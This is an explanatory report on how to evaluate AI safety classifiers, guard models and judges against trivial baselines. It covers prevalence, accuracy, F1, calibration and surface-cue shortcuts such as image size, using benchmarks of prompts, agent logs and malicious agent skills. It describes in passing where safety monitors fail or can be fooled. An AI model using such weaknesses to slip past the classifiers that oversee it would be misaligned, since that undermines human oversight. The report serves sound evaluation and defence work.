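# Trivial Baselines and Metric Choice in Evaluating AI Safety Classifiers

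## Safety labels, their frequencies and the four kinds of outcome

An AI safety classifier reads an input, such as a user's message, a chatbot's reply or the log of an AI agent's actions, and assigns it a safety label. The labels are usually safe and unsafe, though some classifiers grade inputs by severity or urgency. The classifier may be a guard model (a language model trained for this one job), a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge, or a small text classifier. Researchers evaluate it by running it on inputs that people have already labelled, comparing the two sets of labels, and summarising the comparison as a number such as accuracy.

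A classifier's accuracy depends partly on how often each label occurs in the test set. Safety labels are rarely equally common, and if 90% of the items are safe, a rule that labels every item "safe" is 90% accurate even though it ignores their content. Such a rule is called a trivial baseline. A real classifier should at least beat the baseline's score, but on some measures published classifiers do not.

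### Where people use the scores

One use is choosing a guard model. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard reads each prompt before the main model does, and the system may block the prompt or issue a warning if the guard labels it unsafe. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 texts and ranked them only by the share of unsafe texts that each one flagged.

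Researchers also need to check their judges, which are classifiers that label another model's responses. They use these labels to estimate how often that model breaks a policy, completes a task or refuses a harmless request. Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta (2025) point out in their position paper *Balanced Accuracy* that these estimates inform release decisions, so the quality of the judge limits every comparison based on its labels. To pick a judge, researchers score the candidates on a golden set, a collection of prompts and responses with labels they trust.

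Classifiers also sort items for human review, so that people spend their time on those likely to matter. To build *ToxicChat*, a set of prompts from a public chatbot demo, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) treated every prompt below a very low toxicity score as harmless and labelled only the rest by hand. This saved about 60% of the labelling work, and they estimated from a trial sample that the cut-off missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts. Incident reports also need sorting, often into several levels of urgency instead of two labels.

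### The outcome table

In an invented set of 100 prompts, 10 are unsafe and 90 are safe, and a classifier labels 17 of the 100 unsafe. "Unsafe" is the positive label, just as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. Every prompt then falls into one of four cells.

| | Classifier answers "unsafe" | Classifier answers "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 8 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) | 10 |
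| Truly safe | 9 false positives (FP) | 81 true negatives (TN) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

A false negative is a harmful prompt that gets through. A false positive is a harmless one that the system blocks. Five quantities follow from the table:

- Prevalence (π), also known as the base rate or class prior, is the share of items that are truly unsafe: (TP + FN) / all = 10/100 = 10%. It is a property of the set alone.
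- Accuracy is the share of items with the right label: (TP + TN) / all = 89/100 = 89%.
- Precision is the share of "unsafe" answers that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 8/17 = 47.1%.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of truly unsafe items that the classifier finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 8/10 = 80%. Medical writers say sensitivity.
- Specificity, or the true-negative rate (TNR), is the share of truly safe items that the classifier leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 81/90 = 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is one minus this, here 10%.

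Recall and specificity each stay inside one row of the table. Adding more safe prompts of the same kind leaves recall where it was, and adding more unsafe ones leaves specificity where it was. Precision mixes the two rows, and so does accuracy, which is an average of recall and specificity with the label frequencies as weights:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity

For the invented set, this gives an accuracy of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89. If the set instead had 50 unsafe and 50 safe prompts, the same classifier would find 40 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flag 5 of the safe ones. Precision would rise from 47.1% to 40/45 = 88.9%, and accuracy would fall from 89% to 85%.

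The choice of positive label also matters. If "safe" were the positive label in the original table, recall and specificity would swap values and accuracy would stay at 89%, but precision would become the share of "safe" answers that are right, 81/83 or 97.6%. Collot and colleagues consider this asymmetry a weakness of precision, because teams that follow different labelling conventions will report different figures for the same behaviour.

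Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how many unsafe prompts they catch. Chu and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model from Meta, on 665 Taiwanese prompts, of which a fifth (133) were unsafe and 532 were safe. The guard wrongly flagged 14 safe prompts and missed 58 unsafe ones, which leaves 75 true positives and 518 true negatives. Its precision was 84.3%, its recall 56.4% and its specificity 97.4%. Its accuracy (computed here) was 593/665, or 89.2%, almost the same as that of the invented classifier, which finds four in five unsafe prompts, while Llama Guard found just over half.

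"Truly unsafe" means unsafe according to the reference labels, which depend on a policy and on people's judgement. The Taiwanese annotators marked a prompt unsafe only if a guard should block it outright, and left prompts that were merely sensitive for the main model to handle. Chu and colleagues note that a prompt about same-sex marriage might be labelled differently in Taiwan and Singapore. A different policy would move items between the safe and unsafe rows and so change the prevalence.

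### Scores and thresholds

Many classifiers first produce a score for how strongly the input looks unsafe, then label the input "unsafe" if the score is at or above a threshold and "safe" if it is below. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more items, so recall never falls, specificity never rises, and precision usually falls. Guard models built on language models write "safe" or "unsafe" as their first word without showing a score, but one can still be recovered. Chu and colleagues took the probability p that the model gave to its first word, and used p as the score when the word was "unsafe" and 1 − p when it was "safe". They then moved the threshold from 0 to 1 to see how precision changed with recall. Users of a guard with three labels have a similar choice. Alibaba's Qwen Guard, for example, has a middle label, "controversial". Harsh and colleagues found that counting it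 as unsafe raised the guard's recall from 46.8% to 84.0%, which moved it from tenth place to first in their recall ranking, but cut its precision from 89.1% to 68.8%.

### How widely prevalence varies

Published test sets differ greatly in their share of unsafe items. Examples include the Taiwanese prompts, Meta's judge-validation set and three collections about AI agents. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can tell from logs of agents at work whether the agent acted safely. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains longer logs in which nobody attacks the agent and any harm comes from its own mistakes. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains "skills", installable packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do and may carry an attack.

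| Set | Items | Unsafe | Safe | Prevalence of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese guardrail data pool | user prompts | 1,302 | 16,832 | 7.2% |
| Meta judge-validation set | model responses | 83 | 917 | 8.3% |
| R-Judge, released files | agent logs | 301 | 270 | 52.7% |
| HINTBench, synthetic part | agent logs | 400 | 136 | 74.6% |
| MaliciousSkillBench | agent skills | 7,505 | 2,235 | 77.1% |

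The last two percentages are this report's own calculations (400/536 and 7,505/9,740). The R-Judge counts come from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit that found 571 records in the released files, where the original paper reports 569. HINTBench also has 60 logs reconstructed from real office work, half of them unsafe. With these included, the whole set has 430 unsafe and 166 safe logs, so 72.1% are unsafe.

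In most of these sets, the mix of labels results from how the set was built, so the last column does not measure how dangerous prompts, agents or skills are.

About half of the examples in R-Judge are labelled unsafe because Yuan and colleagues tried to balance the two labels. They say that visible risks were rare in the agent applications of the time, so they drew mainly on earlier safety research. When they had too few safe examples, they took unsafe logs and replaced the risky action with a harmless one. In their safe examples, an agent could have caused harm but did not, which makes these examples harder to tell apart from the unsafe ones than everyday logs would be.

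HINTBench instead started with generated safe logs and inserted one to three failures into some of them. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidates, and the final set of 136 safe and 400 unsafe logs was chosen from those that all three accepted. A second test, on partial logs, used 400 safe and 400 unsafe ones.

The ratio of malicious to harmless skills in MaliciousSkillBench depended largely on the supply of trustworthy examples. Six of the eleven collections that supplied its malicious skills contributed no harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also kept 45,966 harmless-looking skills (44,327 after removing duplicates) out of the main set because the evidence that they were harmless was too weak, such as a clean scanner result or the absence of a complaint. Including the deduplicated skills would have lowered the malicious share from 77% to roughly 14%, ignoring any overlap between the pools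 (calculated for this report). The exclusion is defensible because a wrong "harmless" label would spoil the test, but the resulting share doesn't indicate how common malicious skills are in skill marketplaces.

The share of texts labelled unsafe can depend on a single cut-off. In the 79,331 texts that Harsh and colleagues used, most of the labels came from an automatic toxicity score, with any score above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Under this rule, 54.7% of the texts were unsafe. A cut-off of 0.3 would have raised that to 90.6%, and a cut-off of 0.7 would have lowered it to 24.4%. All the safe texts came from just one of the four source datasets.

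Even the Taiwanese pool, which Chu and colleagues present as preserving the real-world distribution, is 7.2% unsafe partly because of how it was built, although that share is close to the 7.1% that Lin and colleagues found in ToxicChat. The team used automatic scores to select 930 of 21,012 distinct chatbot prompts for people to read, and 48 of those were unsafe. That is 0.2% of the total (computed here), which is a lower bound because nobody read the rest. A further 621 unsafe items came from a bulletin board, and a language model with its safety training removed produced 633 more by turning harmless prompts into harmful ones. The safe items came from low-scoring texts in corpora of nearly 100,000, so the final percentage seems to reflect how many of them the team chose to include. For testing, the team changed the share to 20% unsafe, following the earlier Llama Guard work.

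Building sets this way makes sense because rare behaviour is expensive to collect, and a test with only three unsafe items gives almost no information about recall. Collot and colleagues hold that an ideal golden set would be balanced. They explain that teams seldom get one because the true labels are unknown during collection, discarding surplus safe items wastes labels that cost money, and duplicating unsafe items distorts the data.

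The mix of safe and unsafe cases that a classifier receives in use is harder to establish. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chatbot conversations, reports that 2.9% of user turns were toxic, against 3.1% and 6.05% in two earlier logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. But these are the shares that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, and they equal the true shares only if false positives and false negatives cancel out. On ToxicChat, the 2023 version of that tool had a recall of 11.7% and a precision of 84.3%, so it flagged about one prompt for every seven toxic ones (computed here). The tool may well have improved since, but the published rates for chat logs could still be far too low. There is even less evidence for agent logs, where Yuan and colleagues say that visible risks are rare but give no rate.

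"Unsafe" is the rare label in the Taiwanese pool and the judge-validation set, while "safe" is the rare label in HINTBench and MaliciousSkillBench. The constant answer that is right most often is therefore "safe" on the first two sets and "unsafe" on the other two. The rare label also determines whether recall or specificity is less certain, because that rate is calculated from fewer items. On the judge-validation set, one response changes recall, calculated from 83 responses, by 1.2 percentage points, but changes specificity, calculated from 917, by only about 0.1 points. On the synthetic part of HINTBench, specificity is less certain because it is calculated from 136 safe logs, while recall is calculated from 400 unsafe ones. One log there changes specificity by about 0.7 points or recall by 0.25 points.

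## Predicting from label frequency alone, and what it means to lose to it

The simplest trivial baselines are prior-only baselines, which use nothing except how often each label occurs. There are five common ones:

- The majority baseline gives every item the more frequent label.
- A constant rule gives every item a label that somebody picked for another reason. A cautious team might pick "unsafe".
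- Uniform guessing tosses a fair coin for each item.
- Proportional guessing tosses a biased coin that comes up "unsafe" as often as unsafe items occur.
- The probability version gives no label. It reports the prevalence itself as the probability that an item is unsafe, so if 8% of items are unsafe, every item gets 0.08.

### What these rules score

The four rules that give labels are all cases of one rule, which labels an item "unsafe" with probability q whatever the item contains. It flags the same share q of the truly unsafe items and of the safe ones, so its recall is q and its specificity is 1 − q. The formula for accuracy given earlier then becomes

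expected accuracy = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

If a classifier ignores its input and answers "unsafe" with probability q, its expected accuracy is a straight line in q with slope 2π − 1, where π is the share of unsafe items. Expected accuracy is highest at q = 0 if unsafe items are the minority and at q = 1 if they are the majority, so no mixture of the two labels beats the majority baseline. Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus one, is zero for every q.

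The table applies the formula to Meta's judge-validation set (8.3% unsafe) and to MaliciousSkillBench (77.1% malicious). The percentages are computed here.

| Rule | q | Expected accuracy | Judge-validation set | MaliciousSkillBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 0 | 1 − π | 91.7% | 22.9% |
| Always "unsafe" | 1 | π | 8.3% | 77.1% |
| Uniform guessing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Proportional guessing | π | π² + (1 − π)² | 84.8% | 64.6% |

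For the two guessing rules, these figures are averages over many runs. The score from a single run of coin tosses on 54 items has a standard deviation of almost 7 percentage points, so calculating the baseline is better than simulating it once.

Probabilities need other measures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an unsafe item and 0 for a safe one. Lower is better. A rule that gives every item the probability p scores

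π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p²

The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − π), so the score is lowest at p = π, where it equals π(1 − π). Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the rule assigned to the true label. It is also lowest at p = π, where it equals −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π).

On the judge-validation set, these formulas give the prevalence forecast a Brier score of 0.076 and a log loss of 0.286 (computed here). Forecasting 0 for every item, as the always-safe rule does, gives a Brier score of 0.083 and an infinite log loss, because some items with a forecast of 0 are unsafe. Forecasting 0.5 for every item gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. The prevalence forecast is perfectly calibrated, since 8.3% of the items given a probability of 8.3% are unsafe, but it can't distinguish unsafe items from safe ones because it gives every item the same probability.

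### Where the frequencies should come from

A fair baseline uses only information available before the test, so the label frequencies should come from the training data or, for a prompted model with no task-specific training data, from a separate labelled sample. Choosing the majority label from the test set uses the test labels to make the predictions.

Picking the baseline's label from the test set instead of fixing it in advance hardly matters when the set is large and lopsided, but it can noticeably raise the baseline's accuracy when the set is small and balanced. Suppose both labels are equally common in the population and the test has 50 items. A label fixed in advance is right 50% of the time on average, while whichever label is more common in the sample is right about 55.6% of the time on average (computed here from the binomial distribution).

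The choice of which data to take the majority label from matters most when label frequencies differ between training and testing. In one experiment on MaliciousSkillBench, Wang and colleagues trained text classifiers with three sources held out. The training data were 79.8% malicious (5,992 of 7,513 skills), but one held-out source, ATR Skill Security, was 4.4% malicious (21 of 476). A majority baseline taken from the training data labels every skill malicious and is right on 4.4% of that source, while one taken from the source itself is right on 95.6%.

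Their best classifier, a linear model over words and word pairs, found 19 of the 21 malicious skills but also flagged 293 of the 455 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 181/476, or 38.0% (computed here), which is 34 points above the training baseline and 58 points below the baseline of passing every skill from the new source. The first comparison tests whether the classifier learned anything beyond label frequencies that transfers to the new source. The second tests whether its labels are more accurate than passing everything. Both are worth reporting when label frequencies differ this much between the training data and the new source.

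### A judge that scored below the majority baseline

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) compares a language-model judge with a baseline that always gives the same answer, on six kinds of label. Reynolds wrote 18 short prompts that test whether a model can tell an instruction from text that merely contains one, such as a webpage with a command in it. The prompts used harmless dummies for secrets and forbidden words. Three small open models answered each prompt, and Reynolds labelled the 54 responses himself. One of the three models, GLM-4.7-Flash, then acted as the judge and labelled the same responses.

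In the table, κ is Cohen's kappa. It measures how far agreement exceeds what two independent labellers with the same label frequencies would reach, as a fraction of the maximum possible excess. A judge that always gives the same label gets a κ of zero.

| Label | Judge's agreement | Constant answer | κ (95% interval) | Rarer labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 (−0.10 to 0.54) | 0 of 11 "partial" |
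| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 (−0.04 to 0.81) | 3 of 7 violations |
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 (−0.09 to 0.33) | 0 of 11 |
| Risk type | 83.3% | 81.5% | 0.27 (0.00 to 0.46) | 1 of 10 |
| Refusal outcome | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.79) | 2 of 2 refusals |
| Cause of failure | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 6 of 18 |

A constant answer comes within four points of the judge's agreement rates of 88.9% and 98.1%. On safety risk, the judge matched Reynolds's labels 39 times, against 43 for the constant answer, and it matched none of the 11 responses that Reynolds had labelled as risky.

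The published κ shows that the judge did not label all 11 harmless. All 39 matches must lie among the 43 responses with the common label, so the judge gave some other label to the remaining 4. If the scale had only two labels, the judge would also have given the common label to all 11 other responses, using it 50 times in total. The agreement expected by chance would then be (43 × 50 + 11 × 4)/54², or 75.2%, and κ would be (72.2 − 75.2)/(100 − 75.2) = −0.12 (computed here). Reynolds reports +0.14, so the scale must have at least three levels, which fits his supplement's description of the field as a risk level.

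The same arithmetic gives a rough count of the risky responses that the judge flagged. If κ is the ordinary unweighted version, a value of 0.14 requires a chance agreement of about 67.7%. The counts can produce this only if the judge assigned some level of risk to 4 or 5 of the 11, though never the level that Reynolds chose (computed here). On whether a response was risky at all, the judge would then agree with him on 43 or 44 of the 54 responses, which ties the constant answer or beats it by one. Its recall would be 36% or 45% and its specificity 91%, so it would still be a poor safety judge, but it would detect some of the risky responses.

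The sample is too small to say much more. The 54 responses come from only 18 prompts. Reynolds resampled whole prompts to get his intervals, and the interval for safety risk includes zero. A deficit of four responses could come from two prompts, and the high κ for refusals depends on two responses.

The design also had problems. The judge graded 18 of its own responses, its instructions included the expected behaviour for each prompt, and one person wrote both the prompts and the reference labels. Reynolds addressed the first two problems by adding two judges from outside the tested set and running all three judges with and without the expected behaviour. The published results of this rerun cover task success, policy compliance and the cause of failure, but not safety risk.

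| Judge | Expected behaviour | Task success | Policy compliance | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | n/a | 66.7% | 85.2% | 0 of 7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | shown | 66.7% | 88.9% | 3 of 7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | withheld | 63.0% | 87.0% | 3 of 7 |
| Mistral 7B | shown | 64.8% | 72.2% | 5 of 7 |
| Mistral 7B | withheld | 66.7% | 70.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | shown | 77.8% | 92.6% | 6 of 7 |
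| Mistral Small 24B | withheld | 75.9% | 75.9% | 3 of 7 |

When shown the expected behaviour, Mistral 7B scored 13 points below the constant answer on policy compliance but found five of the seven violations. GLM-4.7-Flash scored above the constant answer but found only three. Most of Mistral 7B's errors were on compliant responses, where it disagreed with Reynolds on at least 12 of 46 (computed here). A team that used the baseline as a pass mark would keep the judge that found fewer violations. This example illustrates the problem, but a difference of two responses is weak evidence for ranking the judges.

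Scores above the baseline can mislead too. Mistral Small beat the constant answer on task success by 11 points but never used the label "partial". It matched Reynolds's label on 42 of the 43 responses marked as a success or a failure (computed here) and on none of the 11 marked as a partial success, so it is useless for an evaluation meant to find half-finished tasks.

### Does losing to the baseline mean the classifier learned nothing?

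Accuracy below the majority baseline does not prove that a classifier has learned nothing, even though a rule that ignores the input scores higher.

On 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are unsafe, a classifier with a recall and a specificity of 0.9 flags 45 of the unsafe prompts and 95 of the 950 safe ones. It is right on 45 + 855 = 900 prompts, an accuracy of 0.90, while always answering "safe" gives 0.95. But the classifier is nine times as likely to flag an unsafe prompt as a safe one. Its Youden's J (recall + specificity − 1) is 0.8, compared with zero for always answering "safe".

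The two rules differ only on the prompts that the classifier flags. Each true positive gains one correct answer over the always-safe rule and each false positive loses one, so

accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of always "safe" = (TP − FP) / number of items

The classifier is more accurate than never flagging if its precision is above 0.5, meaning that more than half of its flags are right. In the example its precision is 45/140, or 0.32. A flagged prompt is still more likely to be safe than unsafe, so never flagging is better if only accuracy matters. The classifier is the better choice for anyone who considers a missed harm more than about twice as bad as a false alarm, because it prevents 45 misses while adding 95 false alarms.

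The same condition can be written as recall/FPR > (1 − π)/π. The classifier in the example has a recall/FPR ratio of 9, so it ties with the baseline at a prevalence of 10% and beats it only when prevalence is higher, even though its ability to separate the two kinds of prompt doesn't change.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) asked language models to sort Lithuanian court decisions into ten subject areas. The task is unrelated to safety, but the same baseline applies. Always guessing the most common area would have been 59% accurate, and five of the seven models tested through Amazon's Bedrock service scored below that. Ovcharov concludes that we can learn little from the models' accuracy of 53% to 62%, which seems right. However, their κ values were between 0.36 and 0.47, so the models were clearly using information in the text.

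A more extreme case comes from image safety. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited benchmarks that test whether a model notices when an ordinary request is dangerous in the pictured situation. One benchmark, MSSBench chat, pairs a safe and an unsafe photograph with the same request. For example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. Barrios and Barrios scored each photograph by the probability a model gave to the answer "unsafe" relative to "safe".

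The small model Janus-Pro-1B labelled 51.1% of the photographs correctly, while a constant answer gets 50%. But it gave the unsafe photograph the higher risk score in 76.7% of the 600 pairs. It labelled both photographs correctly in only 2.2% of the pairs and gave both the same label in nearly all the others (computed here), so the two scores were almost always on the same side of the threshold. Differences between the image files may explain some of this ranking. The model's AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one, was 0.712 on the full set and 0.647 on 88 pairs that Barrios and Barrios had matched for image size. The lower figure is still above the 0.5 of a rule that ignores its input.

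If all errors count equally, a classifier with accuracy below the baseline is worse than a constant answer at the threshold and prevalence tested. This does not show that the classifier has learned nothing. Showing that would require evidence that it flags unsafe and safe items at the same rate, with enough items of both kinds to rule out a useful difference.

### Calibrated scores and moving the threshold

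A classifier that produces calibrated scores should not lose to the baseline at all. Calibration means that among the items with score s, a share s is unsafe. Suppose the classifier labels an item unsafe when s is at least 0.5. Among the items with a given score, its labels are then right in a share max(s, 1 − s) of cases. Always answering "safe" is right in a share 1 − s, and always answering "unsafe" in a share s, and neither can exceed the larger of the two. As this holds at every score, it also holds on average:

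E[max(s, 1 − s)] ≥ max(π, 1 − π)

The result holds in expectation, so a calibrated classifier can still lose by chance on a small test set. It also requires the scores to be calibrated for the population that the test items come from. A clear loss on a large test set therefore means that the scores are miscalibrated for that set or that the threshold is not 0.5. There can be a good reason to use another threshold, such as to get high recall.

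The guarantee is weak, because a calibrated classifier may only tie with the baseline. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the calibrated score is 0.32 for a flagged prompt and 5/860, about 0.006, for an unflagged one. Both are below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 labels every prompt safe and gives the baseline's accuracy of 0.95. Although the classifier's labels lose to the baseline or tie with it, its probabilities are clearly better. Their Brier score is 0.036, against 0.0475 for predicting the 5% prevalence every time, and their log loss is 0.119, against 0.199 (computed here).

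If prevalence changes, the scores need correcting. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is unsafe are the prior odds times the strength of the evidence in the item. If π₀ is the prevalence for which the scores are calibrated and π₁ the new one, then

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated for data that are half unsafe, but it is then used on data where 5% of items are unsafe. The prior odds of an item being unsafe fall from 1 to 1/19. An item with a score of 0.9 had odds of 9, so its new odds are 9/19 and its new probability is 0.32. The new probability is 0.5 when the old odds are 19, which corresponds to a score of 0.95. Without any retraining, raising the threshold on the original scores from 0.5 to 0.95 therefore gives the most accurate labels at the new prevalence.

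Correcting for prevalence works only if safe and unsafe items each look the way they did before and only their frequencies change. This condition seems to fail on MaliciousSkillBench. Wang and colleagues' word-based classifier wrongly flagged 11.3% of harmless ATR skills when its training data included other skills from that source, and 64.4% when it did not. The two tests used different items, and Wang and colleagues warn against a causal reading, but correcting for prevalence alone cannot account for a change in how harmless skills are written.

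One also has to know the new prevalence. Barrios and Barrios tested a substitute that needs no labels, setting the threshold at the batch's average score. This worked well for the two open models that ranked best on MSSBench chat, where half the cases are unsafe. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, was 69.8% accurate with its own labels, 76.9% with the batch-average threshold, and 79.0% with the best possible single threshold. The method helped much less at lower prevalence. Among models with an AUROC above 0.70, the median share of the possible gain that it recovered fell from 65.9% in half-unsafe batches to 30.8% in batches with one unsafe scene in ten. A threshold at the batch average will usually put a good part of the batch on each side, whatever the batch contains. When a batch held only unsafe scenes, a combination of two models flagged just 52.5% of them.

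### Does beating the baseline mean the classifier detects harm?

A classifier that does not separate harmful items from harmless ones at all may still beat a prior-only baseline if the wrong baseline is chosen. Wang and colleagues trained a deliberately crude model on MaliciousSkillBench using only five features of a skill's instruction file: its length in characters and its numbers of lines, headings, code blocks and web links. On the three held-back sources, the model had a macro-F1 of 0.483, compared with 0.377 for labelling everything malicious. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the two classes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

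But the model flagged about 44.7% of the malicious skills and 45.7% of the harmless ones, so it could not tell them apart (the first rate is computed here from the published balanced accuracy of 0.495). Randomly labeling skills "malicious" at the same overall rate would give a macro-F1 of about 0.488 (computed here), slightly better than the model's. The always-malicious rule is easy to beat on macro-F1 because its F1 for the harmless class is zero. A fair test would compare the model with whichever prior-only rule scores highest on the chosen measure.

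When the five-feature model had seen all the sources in training, it separated the classes slightly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.568 and a macro-F1 of 0.486, compared with 0.435 for the always-malicious rule. But its accuracy on that test set was only about 50% by the published rates, while the rule's was 77% (computed here). The word-based classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.932 on the same test, so these five features cannot explain most of its performance. It may still have relied on other shortcuts, and its macro-F1 of 0.665 on the held-back sources suggests that it had partly learned the writing style of skills in particular collections.

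The five-feature model is a surface-cue baseline, meaning one that uses only properties of the input that should have no bearing on harm, such as length, file format or origin. Comparing such a baseline with a prior-only one, which predicts from label frequency alone, shows how much accidental differences between the classes can add to performance.

The most striking surface cue in the audit by Barrios and Barrios is image size. On the 1,200 cases of MSSBench chat, a rule that labels a scene unsafe whenever the image's longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. The benchmark's safe images come from COCO, a standard photo collection, and its unsafe ones come from the web, where images tend to be larger. When Barrios and Barrios chose the cut-off on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the accuracy was again 82.3%. They then built a set of 88 pairs matched for image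 size.

| Classifier | Full set | Size-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 66.5% |

On the full set, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule. Muse Spark and DeepSeek were statistically tied with it, and the other four models did worse. Correcting for label frequency would not reveal the problem, because the set is balanced and the rule's J is 0.65 (0.930 + 0.717 − 1, computed here). A rule that does not assess danger can beat every prior-only baseline. All seven models also beat the 50% baseline, so that comparison alone cannot show whether a model is responding to the scene or to the size of the file.

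The better models seem to have relied on the scene rather than the image's size, though we could not have known this from the benchmark alone. When Barrios and Barrios resized every image to the same dimensions and scored four open models again, the AUROC of the two best fell by only 0.013 and 0.006. None of the commercial models showed a clear drop in accuracy on the 212 cases where the size rule fails, and their scores barely fell on the matched pairs. There are only 88 matched pairs, so differences of up to 4.5 points between the commercial models are not reliable. The two image sources may also still differ in style.

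In other cases models do rely on the cue. Ovcharov had models decide whether a Dutch court document was a judgment or an advisory opinion. The document usually states which it is, so a keyword search for the label names near the top was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the majority label. After he masked those words, the search fell to 51%. One of the nine models fell from 100% to 52%, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost a tenth of a point, although their scores on the original documents were nearly identical. A surface-cue baseline shows only that the shortcut exists, so finding out which models rely on it requires removing the cue and running the same models again. A simpler check on the training process is to train on shuffled labels, which should leave nothing to learn.

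Another such baseline withholds part of the input. In HoliSafe, another benchmark in the image audit, the safe and unsafe cases in each pair share one photograph and differ only in the request. Without the image, the best of fourteen open models still reached an AUROC of 0.914, and seven of the fourteen ranked the cases better than they did with it. Unlike image size, the wording of a request is a legitimate sign of danger, so this is not a leak. But because a model can score well from the wording alone, a high score on HoliSafe is weak evidence that it can recognise danger in a picture.

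Whether relying on a simple cue is a flaw depends on how the policy defines harm. Reynolds also ran automatic checks on his 54 responses, mostly searches for forbidden words. These marked 11 responses as high priority, including all seven policy violations, of which the original judge had found three. Most of the violations consisted of printing a particular word, so searching for that word was the right test. A word search is less useful when context matters. One model repeated a dummy secret while refusing to reveal it, and Reynolds still labelled that response compliant.

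## F1 on the unsafe class and the rule that always answers "unsafe"

When harm is rare, most of a classifier's accuracy comes from harmless items that it correctly leaves alone. F1 leaves those items out. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one chosen class, here the unsafe one:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

On the invented set of 100 prompts, the classifier had 8 true positives, 9 false positives and 2 false negatives, which gives an F1 of 16/27, or 0.593. The formula leaves out the 81 true negatives, so safe prompts affect F1 only when the classifier wrongly flags them. If the set held another 10,000 safe prompts and the classifier labeled them all safe, its accuracy would rise from 89% to 99.9%, but its F1 would stay at 0.593.

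Always answering "safe" produces no true positives, so its F1 is zero. Always answering "unsafe" produces no false negatives, and every safe item becomes a false positive. As shares of the whole set, TP is then π and FP is 1 − π, so

F1 of always "unsafe" = 2π / (2π + 1 − π) = 2π / (1 + π)

When a share π of the items is unsafe, a rule that flags a random share q of all items has an expected F1 of 2πq/(π + q). This rises with q, so flagging everything gives the highest expected F1 of any rule that ignores the items' content, whatever the prevalence.

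| Prevalence | Always "unsafe" | Fair coin | Proportional guessing | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.857 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0 |

For a real classifier, F1 in terms of its rates is

F1 = 2π × recall / [π(1 + recall) + (1 − π) × FPR]

Setting this above 2π/(1 + π) and simplifying gives the condition for beating the always-unsafe rule:

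recall > π + (1 − π) × FPR

To beat the always-"unsafe" rule on F1, even a classifier that never raises a false alarm must find a larger share of the unsafe items than their prevalence in the dataset, which is easy when 5% of items are unsafe but hard when 75% are.

### The audit of R-Judge

R-Judge, a set of agent logs from Yuan and colleagues, uses F1 on the unsafe class as its main score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues ran 22 models released in 2024–25 on R-Judge's 571 records and excluded one model because 21% of its answers could not be parsed. Since 301 of the records are unsafe, a rule that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 602/872, or 0.690. Five of the remaining 21 models scored below that, with F1 between 0.30 and 0.57.

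The table shows some of the models. The audit reports specificity and balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and specificity), so recall can be calculated from them. Recall and the two-digit F1 scores were calculated for this report from rounded figures, so they may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
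| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
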